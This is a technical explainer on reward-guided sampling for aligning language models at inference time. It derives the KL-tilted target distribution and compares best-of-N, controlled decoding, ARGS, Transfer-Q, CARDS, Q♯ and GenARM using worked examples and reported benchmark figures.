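# Reward-guided reweighting and importance-weighted perturbation for aligning language models at inference time

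## The distribution that reward-guided sampling aims at

Reward-guided sampling, also called inference-time alignment, is a family of methods for bringing a language model's answers closer to human preferences without changing its weights. A second model, the reward model, gives text a numerical score, and a sampling procedure uses the scores to shift the language model's output towards text that scores well. The language model is called the base model here, though its developer may already have tuned it to follow instructions. The usual alternative is training-time alignment, in which developers adjust the weights until the model gives good answers unaided.

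The most common reason to guide sampling with a reward instead of fine-tuning is cost. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, point out that fine-tuning a large model needs hardware most users lack, whereas a reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers, and one reward model can serve several base models. Sometimes outsiders cannot train the weights at all, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) mentions. Users also disagree about what they want. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, note that training needs a new run for every balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, while a sampler can take the balance as a setting. Preferences also change over time, as Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so a reward that suited people when a model came out may not suit them later,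 and replacing a reward model is easier than retraining the model it steers. However, reward guidance makes generation less efficient. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) attributes most of the inefficiency of existing methods to repeated calls to an external reward model.

Most of these methods, and the training they replace, approximate the same probability distribution over responses. Its formula is short, and most of the difficulty is in sampling from it.

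### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model's last layer computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. A sampler draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y with T tokens is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

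p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Adding a number to one token's logit multiplies that token's probability, relative to every other token's, by the exponential of the number, so adding 0.69 doubles it. Many reward-guided methods adjust logits in this way, which requires access to the model's internals. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) distinguishes algorithms that choose individual tokens, which typically need logits or next-token probabilities, from algorithms that work on partial or complete texts. Someone whose commercial service returns only finished text has to use the second kind.

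### How a reward model learns its scores

The training data consist of comparisons. A labeller, human or AI, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

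P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The first response's score minus the second's is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first. The probability of that preference is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first response leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two.

The reward model itself is normally a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the following loss small on average, where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected:

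loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, 0.13 when the right response leads by two points, and 2.13 when the wrong one leads by two points, so pairs in the wrong order change the weights most.

A well-documented early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. In a test that held out one group of labellers at a time, reward models predicted the held-out group's choices about 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the groups they were trained on. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward is therefore an estimate of a noisy judgement, which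 is why optimising hard against it can raise the score while true quality falls. A later section covers this problem, called over-optimisation.

Because only differences enter the loss, the scores have no meaningful zero. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, and a 3 on one prompt need not indicate a better response than a 1 on another. OpenAI set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the preferences it implies nor the best policy under the objective below. The scale of the scores does matter. Doubling every reward makes the predicted preferences more lopsided and, as shown later, has exactly the same effect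 on sampling as halving β.

### The objective and its solution

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why maximising expected reward is a poor objective for a language model. The optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The model therefore loses the variety of the original, along with any useful measure of its own uncertainty.

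Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of training-time alignment, therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Writing p for the base model's distribution and q for any candidate to replace it, the objective is to choose q so as to maximise

E_q[r(x, y)] − β × KL(q ‖ p)

Here E_q is the average over responses drawn from q. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)); it is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly moving away from the base model is penalized, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

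Finding the best q takes a few lines of algebra. First, write the whole objective as one average:

E_q[ r(x, y) − β log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, with −β as a factor in front:

−β × E_q[ log( q(y | x) / (p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The denominator looks like a distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and divide by it:

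Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), summing over all responses y

p_β(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With this definition the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ p_β)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals p_β, so the tilted distribution p_β is the unique solution. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves p_β unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. Rewards appear only divided by β, so doubling them has the same effect as halving β.

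Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. This reading is useful in practice because it separates the choice of which distribution to aim at from the choice of how to approximate it. A system can fail because the reward is wrong, which makes the target itself bad, or because its samples do not follow the target. Better sampling fixes only the second problem and may worsen the effects of the first.

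### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with the base probabilities and rewards in the table.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39. Multiplying the base probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75. Dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column. At β = 0.5 the exponents double, C's multiplier rises to about 55, and C goes from the base model's least likely response to the most likely one. A very large β would leave the base distribution almost unchanged, and a β close to zero would put nearly all the probability on C.

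In the β = 1 column, tilting multiplies the base model's odds of C against A by 7.39. This factor matches the preferences of labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model, who prefer C to A with odds of 7.39 to 1.

At β = 1, the base model's objective is 0.35, which is its expected reward, because its divergence penalty is zero. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a divergence of 3.00, for a total of −1.00. The tilted distribution has an expected reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.56. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gain in expected reward over the base model equals β times the sum of KL(p_β ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ p_β). In the example, these divergences are 0.25 and 0.21, and the expected reward rises by their sum, 0.46. No method can achieve a higher expected reward at the same divergence from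 the base model, so the tilted distribution is a benchmark for other methods as well as a target.

### Reaching the target by training

RLHF approaches p_β by trial and error. A copy of the base model generates a response, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the copy's weights to make responses more likely if their scores are high after subtracting the penalty. For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts.

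Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the loop and the separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for the tilted distribution for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(p_β(y | x) / p(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome term β log Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss on preference pairs made up entirely of probabilities that language models can compute:

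loss = −log σ( β log(q(y_w | x) / p(y_w | x)) − β log(q(y_l | x) / p(y_l | x)) )

Adjusting the weights of q to minimise the DPO loss moves q towards the tilted distribution of whichever reward best explains the labellers' choices. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO in comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO extensively because it is simpler.

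Training does not guarantee that a model reaches the target distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward at each level of divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task, and found that PPO and a newer related method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), stayed well below it.

### Why nobody samples from it directly

The numerator of p_β is easy to compute for any one finished response, because the base model gives its probability and the reward model gives its score. The difficulty is computing Z(x), which sums over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of just 100 tokens.

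One can estimate Z(x) from a sample of responses, but the estimate is poor when rare responses contribute much of Z. In the example at β = 0.5, response C contributes 52% of Z but has only a 5% chance of appearing in each draw, so ten draws miss it about 60% of the time. Real prompts have far rarer responses with far larger multipliers, and the estimate gets worse as β shrinks.

Rashid and colleagues observe that when a response is built token by token, the sum over the candidates for a single next token is tractable. But the correct probability of the next token under p_β still depends on the rewards of all the responses that could follow from it.

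The simplest approximation avoids Z altogether. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses from the base model, scores each one and keeps the highest. Lambert notes that related techniques often sit behind the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which spend extra computation on each query. If no two responses tie, the probability that best-of-N returns y is

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

where F(y) is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this formula to compare best-of-N with the tilted distribution. In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. Its expected reward is 0.95, where a tilted distribution at the same divergence from the base model would earn 0.99.

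That is close, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same on their two tasks, where best-of-N nearly reached the theoretical limit. But best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, the three best-of-N probabilities above would not change, while the tilted distribution would put nearly all its probability on C. Best-of-N is also limited to responses sampled from the base model, and at N = 4, C is missing from the sample 81% of the time, whatever its reward.

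Methods that try to do better, or as well with less computation, intervene in one of three places. Some still sample a set of responses and weight, discard or extend them according to their rewards. Others, such as AISP, add noise to the hidden state from which the model computes its logits, and give more weight to the noise that led to high rewards. The largest group, which includes GenARM, changes the probabilities of the next token. The simplest version, set out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), adds r/β to the logarithm of each candidate's probability. Methods in this group therefore need a reward for a response that is not yet finished.

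## Scoring a response that is not finished

The tilted distribution itself determines what score an unfinished response should get. Let s be a prefix, meaning the part of the response generated so far, and let sv be the same prefix with the token v added. The probability that a response from p_β begins with s is the sum of p_β(y | x) over every response y that begins with s. Taking the base model's probability of s out of that sum leaves an average over the ways in which the base model might finish:

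p_β(s | x) = p(s | x) × E_p[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s] / Z(x)

The prefix value V(s) is β times the logarithm of that average:

V(s) = β log E_p[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s]

The probability of v as the next token is p_β(sv | x) divided by p_β(s | x). Z(x) cancels, which leaves the exact next-token rule:

p_β(v | x, s) = p(v | x, s) × exp(V(sv)/β) / exp(V(s)/β)

The denominator is the same for every v, so a sampler only has to multiply each candidate's base probability by exp(V(sv)/β) and renormalise. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule in *Q♯* by working backwards from the end of the response, and credit it to earlier reinforcement learning work.

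For a finished response, the prefix value is the reward, and for an empty prefix it is β log Z(x). For a partial response, scoring each candidate token requires averaging over all its completions, which is usually as intractable as computing Z(x). Practical methods replace V(sv) with a substitute that takes less compute, and they differ mainly in which substitute they use.

### Prefix value and expected reward

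The most natural substitute is the expected reward, the plain average of r over the base model's completions, but it can give a very different answer. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write token A or token B next. After A, the final reward is 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. After B, it is always 1.

At β = 1, the average of exp(r/β) after A is 0.1 × exp(3) + 0.9 ≈ 2.91, and after B it is exp(1) ≈ 2.72. The exact rule therefore gives A a probability of 2.91 / (2.91 + 2.72), or about 52%. The expected reward is only 0.3 after A against 1 after B, and tilting by it gives A about 33%. Stronger steering moves the two rules in opposite directions:

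| | Average of exp(r/β) after A | Average of exp(r/β) after B | Probability of A, exact rule | Probability of A, tilting by expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% | 33% |
| β = 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.39 | 85% | 20% |

The reason is that expected reward and the prefix value are based on different assumptions about how the response will be finished. Expected reward is calculated as if the base model finishes it unaided, and then A usually earns no reward. Zhou and colleagues show that the prefix value is the highest total of reward minus divergence penalty that any sampler can reach from that point on, so it accounts for later steering. At β = 0.5, a sampler that has chosen A and keeps following the exact rule reaches the reward of 3 about 98% of the time. Over the whole example, the exact sampler's expected reward is 2.64, compared with 1.38 for a sampler that uses expected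 reward to tilt the choice between A and B and follows the exact rule afterwards.

The prefix value is always at least the expected reward, and equals it when all completions of the prefix score the same. When β is large, the gap is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β. Expected reward is therefore a reasonable approximation to the prefix value when steering is gentle, but a poor one when steering strongly towards good completions that the base model rarely generates.

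### Controlled decoding: learning the expected reward

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (October 2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues score an unfinished response by its expected reward. They train a separate model, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward the base model would get by continuing from a given prefix. The sampler then multiplies each next token's probability by the exponential of its predicted reward divided by β. They prove that this policy is optimal for an objective that weighs reward against divergence one token at a time, and note that this objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO. Therefore, even with a perfect prefix scorer, the sampler would not draw from p_β.

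The prefix scorer is trained in one of two ways. The first adapts FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021). The base model generates a complete response, the reward model scores it, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that score from every prefix of the response. Because the loss is squared error, the best prediction for a prefix is the average reward over the base model's possible completions. The second method, CD-Q, uses the reward model's score as the target only at the last token. At every earlier position, the target is the scorer's own prediction one token later, averaged over the base model's next-token probabilities. CD-Q can learn from existing responses, whereas the first method needs new ones from the base model.

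The scorer can also rank blocks of text. The sampler draws K continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. In tests on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, this worked better than adjusting single tokens. When the reward was response length, choosing among 6 blocks did about as well as best-of-50. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise control improved little on the baselines, while blockwise control improved on them a lot but still did worse than best-of-N. One weakness was the scorer, which matched human preferences on about 63% of held-out pairs of complete responses, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied its training signal.

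A prefix scorer depends in principle on the base model, since the same prefix has a different expected reward when a different model finishes it. Rashid and colleagues object that a new base model therefore needs a new scorer. In practice, Mudgal and colleagues moved their scorer without retraining to two other PaLM 2 models, where it performed on par with best-of-N. Those models belong to one family, so the test is weak evidence of how a scorer would perform with an unrelated model.

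### ARGS: scoring the prefix anyway

In February 2024, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, dispensed with the prefix scorer. Their method takes an ordinary reward model, which has learned only from complete responses, and applies it to the unfinished text. At each step the base model proposes its k most likely tokens. The reward model reads the prefix once with each candidate appended, and the candidate's total score is

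log p(v | x, s) + w × r(x, sv)

The weight w corresponds to 1/β. The sampler either takes the candidate with the highest total or draws one with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. If r(x, sv) equaled the prefix value, drawing at temperature 1 would follow the exact rule, except that it is restricted to k candidates.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on LLaMA-7B, a model from early 2023, using HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. With ten candidates and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.56% higher than when always choosing the most likely token. Rewards have no meaningful zero, so the percentage shows little beyond the direction of the change, and the same reward model both steered and scored the responses. In a more informative test, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated the ARGS answer better or tied 64.33% of the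 time.

Average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole response. Exact sampling would not show this decline, because lowering β never lowers the expected reward of p_β. The decline may come partly from always taking the top candidate, but it would also be expected if prefix scores poorly predict the scores of finished responses.

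### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues give a theoretical reason to distrust such scores. The Bradley–Terry loss compares complete responses, so training constrains only their scores. One can write the score of a response as the sum of its token rewards, and the score of a prefix as the sum up to that point. The loss fixes the total but not how it is divided among the tokens. They prove (Theorem 1) that a reward model can minimise the loss perfectly and still assign any score to a prefix.

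Their example is a reward model that gives the entire reward to the last token and zero to every other token. It ranks complete responses correctly, but in ARGS it adds zero to every candidate's score until the final token, so the base model writes nearly the whole response without guidance.

The theorem concerns what the loss guarantees, and a real network might still generalise sensibly from full texts to partial ones. To check this, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries and left them whole or cut them off at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the cut ones, which is no better than chance. With about ten pairs at each length, and ties left out, these figures are only suggestive.

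Rashid and colleagues fix this by training the reward model directly on prefixes. If labellers preferred one response to another, they treat the first i tokens of the preferred response as better than the first i tokens of the other, for many values of i. Many of these labels are questionable individually, because two responses may begin equally well, but the errors average out over a large dataset. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a response beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second.

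Log-odds of winning are well defined, but they differ from the prefix value. In the example with tokens A and B, suppose the base model writes the responses and the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A response starting with A then beats one starting with B about 33% of the time: 88% of the time when it earns 3, and 27% when it earns 0. Tilting by the log-odds gives A a probability of 33% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 0.5, almost the same as tilting by expected reward.

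Their Theorem 3 describes the policy that results. For each length i, one can define a tilted distribution π_i over prefixes of that length, with the prefix score as the reward. The next-token probabilities then satisfy

π(v | x, s) ∝ π_i(sv | x) / π_i₋₁(s | x), where sv has i tokens

If π_i and π_i₋₁ came from a single distribution over full responses, their ratio would be that distribution's next-token rule. In general they do not, because summing π_i over the possible last tokens does not give π_i₋₁. The sampler therefore follows a ratio of two different RLHF policies, and the pair changes at every step. Rashid and colleagues accept this to keep the computation tractable. They also argue that no prefix length is better justified than another, but the full length is, because labellers judged complete responses and users read them.

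The repair helped in the experiments, but unevenly. The table shows the average reward that a separate reward model for full responses assigned over 100 prompts. Higher rewards are better within a column, and most standard errors are between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | Summaries, GPT2-large | Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | General instructions, Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
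| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on prefixes | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

Training on prefixes beat ARGS and controlled decoding on all three tasks, but on dialogue only its gain over the base model by itself was statistically significant. On summaries it matched PPO, and GPT-4 preferred its output to that of ARGS 73% of the time and to that of PPO 56% of the time. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to its answers in 59% of comparisons. DPO is a weak baseline on general instructions, where it scored below the model it was meant to improve. The ranking may not hold for current models, because GPT2-large dates from 2019 and the two 7B models from 2023.

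### Transfer-Q: finishing the response first

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, May 2024) also gets around Theorem 1, by using the reward model to score only finished responses. At each step, the sampler takes ten candidate tokens, completes the response once from each, and scores the ten results. It multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(score/α), where α is a parameter, then draws the next token and discards the completions.

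The completions come from a model that has already been aligned, typically with DPO, rather than from the untuned base model. The sampler also adjusts this aligned model's next-token probabilities. The completions are used to estimate how well a response will turn out if good text follows, which corrects controlled decoding's underestimates for tokens like A in the example. However, if the aligned model already sampled from p_β, its next-token probabilities would be exact and would need no adjustment. Tilting them again pushes the output past that target, towards higher reward and greater divergence from the base model. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this divergence is at most (1/β + T/α) times the maximum reward, for a response of T tokens and rewards between zero and that maximum. The limit grows with T, so it allows longer responses to diverge further.

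If the available model was aligned to a different reward, the sampler can multiply each completion's score by an importance weight, which corrects for drawing the completion from one distribution instead of another. By the formula for the tilted distribution, this weight is proportional to exp((r − r′)/β), where r is the reward the user wants and r′ is the reward the existing model was aligned to. When the two rewards differ strongly, a few completions have most of the total weight, and an estimate from one completion per candidate becomes very noisy.

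In GPT-4's comparisons on three setups with models of about 7 billion parameters, Transfer-Q won or tied 70–77% of the time against DPO, 68–74% against ARGS applied to the same DPO models, and 65–67% against controlled decoding. The last comparison used an approximate version of controlled decoding without a trained scorer, because the original code was not available. Transfer-Q also generates a lot of text that it then discards. For a 100-token response with ten candidates at each step, the completions total roughly 50,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues cite this extra computation as a reason for having a reward model predict next-token rewards directly.

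### CARDS: accepting or rejecting segments

In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (June 2024), Li, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary reward models but chose more carefully where to apply them. Their method, CARDS, scores the text only at the end of a segment that makes sense by itself. It finds these breaks using the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. Entropy is usually low in the middle of a phrase and high where the next one starts, so CARDS ends the segment when the entropy passes a threshold or the segment reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

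The base model writes one segment, and the reward model scores the whole response so far. CARDS accepts the segment with probability

min(1, exp((r − τ)/β))

where τ is a reward threshold. After a rejection, the base model writes a new segment from the same point. With β = 0.5, a segment that leaves the score one point short of the threshold has a 14% chance of acceptance. The threshold rises in a straight line as the response grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher, and ends at a reward that the user chooses. Setting the goal higher means more rejections.

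Rejection sampling reproduces a tilted distribution exactly only when the threshold τ is at least as high as every possible score. CARDS sets τ lower to save time, so all segments above it have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their scores. CARDS also makes a second approximation by treating the reward model's score at a break as the prefix value. Li and colleagues argue that the score at such breaks approximates the expected reward, but even if it does, the gap between expected reward and prefix value remains.

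The CARDS experiments tested LLaMA-7B on the helpful and harmless dialogues. Scores at entropy-based breaks correlated strongly with the scores of the finished responses, and much more closely than scores at fixed intervals did. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which allows prefix scores to be informative but does not guarantee it. But *TreeBoN* (2024), which combines best-of-N with a tree search, examined responses longer than 128 tokens, which the CARDS experiments left out. It found that when a third of the response was complete, the partial score had little correlation with the final one, even at semantically complete breaks. This is a serious limit because guidance could change the most in the early segments of long answers.

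On Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, CARDS raised the average reward to 12.49, compared with 8.85 for ARGS and 6.59 for PPO. These scores came from the same reward model that steered CARDS. GPT-4, used as a second judge, gave the three methods similar average ratings out of 10, with 7.65 for CARDS, 7.57 for ARGS and 7.38 for PPO. CARDS remains a standard baseline, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) compares against it using the same rising threshold.

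### Learning the prefix value itself

Q♯ (Zhou et al., February 2025) is designed to follow the exact rule. For each prefix, it learns the whole distribution of final rewards under the base model rather than just their average. That distribution gives the average of exp(r/β) for any β, so the same trained model works at every steering strength.

In mathematics, an answer is either right or wrong, so the distribution reduces to the probability q that the base model will finish correctly. The exact multiplier for a token is then 1 − q + q × exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments, this is almost proportional to q, so a token with a 90% chance of success gets 1.8 times the multiplier of one with a 50% chance. Tilting by expected reward uses exp(q/β) instead, which favours the first token by a factor of 55. On a hard problem, where the two chances might be 2% and 1%, the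 exact rule doubles the odds of the better token, while expected reward raises them by only 11%. Expected reward therefore steers much more strongly than the exact rule when the base model is already likely to succeed, and much more weakly on hard problems, where the model needs help.

The experiments fit this pattern. On school-level word problems, a 1-billion-parameter value model steered Llama 3 8B (2024). Accuracy rose from 69.1% without guidance to 77.8% with controlled decoding and 78.4% with Q♯. Q♯ also stayed closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 2.65, compared with 6.39 for controlled decoding. On harder competition problems, controlled decoding lowered accuracy slightly, from 25.4% to 24.9%, while Q♯ raised it to 27.1%, again with less than half the divergence. Some of Q♯'s advantage may come from its training data. Q♯ trains on responses that the guided sampler begins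 and the base model finishes, so the training prefixes resemble those the value model will score in use, whereas controlled decoding trains on responses that the base model wrote alone.

A learned value is an estimate, and its small errors can accumulate over a long response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a base model that writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and a target that forbids *c*. With exact values, the sampler would write *a* and *b* half the time each. If the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the sampler writes *a* 52.4% of the time. That error is hard to notice in a short text, but over 10,000 tokens it produces about 240 extra *a*s, nearly five standard deviations above the expected number, and the output distribution hardly overlaps with the target.

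In a second example, the estimates are correct but arrive one token late. The score cannot help choose the current token, so the sampler behaves like the unguided base model, but the score does show whether the previous token was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that either adds a token or deletes the last one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the estimated values. They prove that the sampler can approach the target distribution, without the error growing with length, if the scores of finished responses are correct and the errors on prefixes are bounded.

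## Reward models that score every next token: GenARM

Most of the methods above score a prefix by training a separate value model, running the reward model once per candidate token, or finishing the response first. GenARM, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2024, scores all candidate tokens at once by restricting the form of the reward. Its reward model is a second language model, and a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that this model assigns to the response. Because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, each pass yields a score for every candidate.

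### A reward made of token probabilities

Write g for the second model's distribution. Xu and colleagues call such a model an autoregressive reward model, because it handles text one token at a time, each given the tokens before it. The reward of a response with T tokens is

r(x, y) = log g(y | x) = log g(y₁ | x) + log g(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log g(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Unlike an ordinary reward model, an autoregressive one keeps the usual last layer of a language model, with one output per vocabulary token. It learns from the same comparisons of complete responses, with nearly the same loss:

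loss = −log σ( β_r log g(y_w | x) − β_r log g(y_l | x) )

Nobody labels individual tokens, so training shifts token probabilities until the totals for whole responses agree with the labellers' choices. Xu and colleagues trained a model on comparisons about harmlessness and coloured the tokens in two answers by score. "Respect" and "kind" scored high in the harmless answer, and "ignore" and "cruel" scored low in the harmful one.

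The constant β_r sets how large a gap in log probability corresponds to a given strength of preference. At 0.05, the value in the main experiment, a response whose log probability is 20 points higher than another's is preferred in 73% of comparisons. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, that gap amounts to raising each token's probability by about 22%.

To generate text, the sampler multiplies the two models' next-token probabilities and renormalises:

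π(v | x, s) ∝ p(v | x, s) × g(v | x, s)^(1/β)

Each new token takes one pass through the base model and one through the reward model. The strength of steering depends on both the training constant β_r and the sampling constant β. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the reward is β_r log g, so sampling with β = 1 after training with β_r = 0.05 targets the tilted distribution with β = 0.05 on that scale. The DPO model in the same experiment used β = 0.1, so GenARM's steering was nominally twice as strong.

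### Training without the base model

The DPO loss compares two values of β log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)), which *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) and other papers call the implicit reward. GenARM's loss leaves out p.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) points out that p acts in DPO as a margin that differs from pair to pair. If the base model already gives the preferred response a higher probability, the trained model has to favour it by correspondingly more. The same paper proposes a loss that leaves out p and discounts later tokens. Without the discount, this loss is the same as GenARM's. *AlphaDPO* (2024) interprets leaving out p as replacing the base model with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For GenARM, this interpretation is exact only when the two responses are equally long, because every extra token makes a response less likely under a uniform distribution.

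DPO merges the preference with one particular base model, whereas GenARM stores it in a separate reward model. For example, suppose the base model gives the preferred response four times the probability of the other one, labellers favour it by 2 to 1, and β and β_r are both 1. DPO trains a model that favours the preferred response by 8 to 1. GenARM trains a reward model that favours it by 2 to 1, and multiplying by the base model's 4 to 1 gives the same 8 to 1.

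A separate reward model can steer a base model that played no part in its training, including a much larger one. Several reward models, one for each objective, can also steer a base model together, an approach that *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) develop further. However, the reward model and the base model must divide text into the same tokens so that their probabilities for each token can be multiplied. *TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one reward model for each family of base models.

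The separation is also less clean in practice than in the calculation. Xu and colleagues start training g from an existing language model, so g also contains that model's general expectations about text, including its mistakes. If g started as a copy of the base model and learned nothing, the sampler at β = 1 would draw from p², renormalised at each token. This is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens more strongly but reflects no preference. Some earlier methods avoid this by steering with the ratio between a small tuned model and the same model before tuning, which leaves only the effect of the tuning, but they have to run two small models instead of one.

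### What Theorem 3 proves

Requiring the reward to be a log probability looks like a severe restriction, since log probabilities are never positive and the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. Theorem 3 in the GenARM paper shows that nothing is lost. Take any reward r and define

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − log Σ exp(r(x, z)), summing over all responses z

The exponentials of r̂ are positive and sum to one, so r̂ is the log of a probability distribution over responses, and any such distribution factorises into next-token probabilities. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it changes neither the preferences nor the tilted distribution, as Rafailov and colleagues showed. For three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, as in the opening example, g would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Multiplying these values by the base probabilities and renormalising gives the same tilted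 distribution as before. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends both the reward model and the theorem to models that also take images as input.

Xu and colleagues also prove that this log-probability form is unique. If two log probabilities differ only by a function of the prompt, that function must be zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Uniqueness partly answers Rashid and colleagues' objection that prefix scores can be arbitrary. With a log-probability reward, the probability of a prefix must equal the total probability of all responses that begin with it, so the scores of complete responses determine the scores of prefixes.

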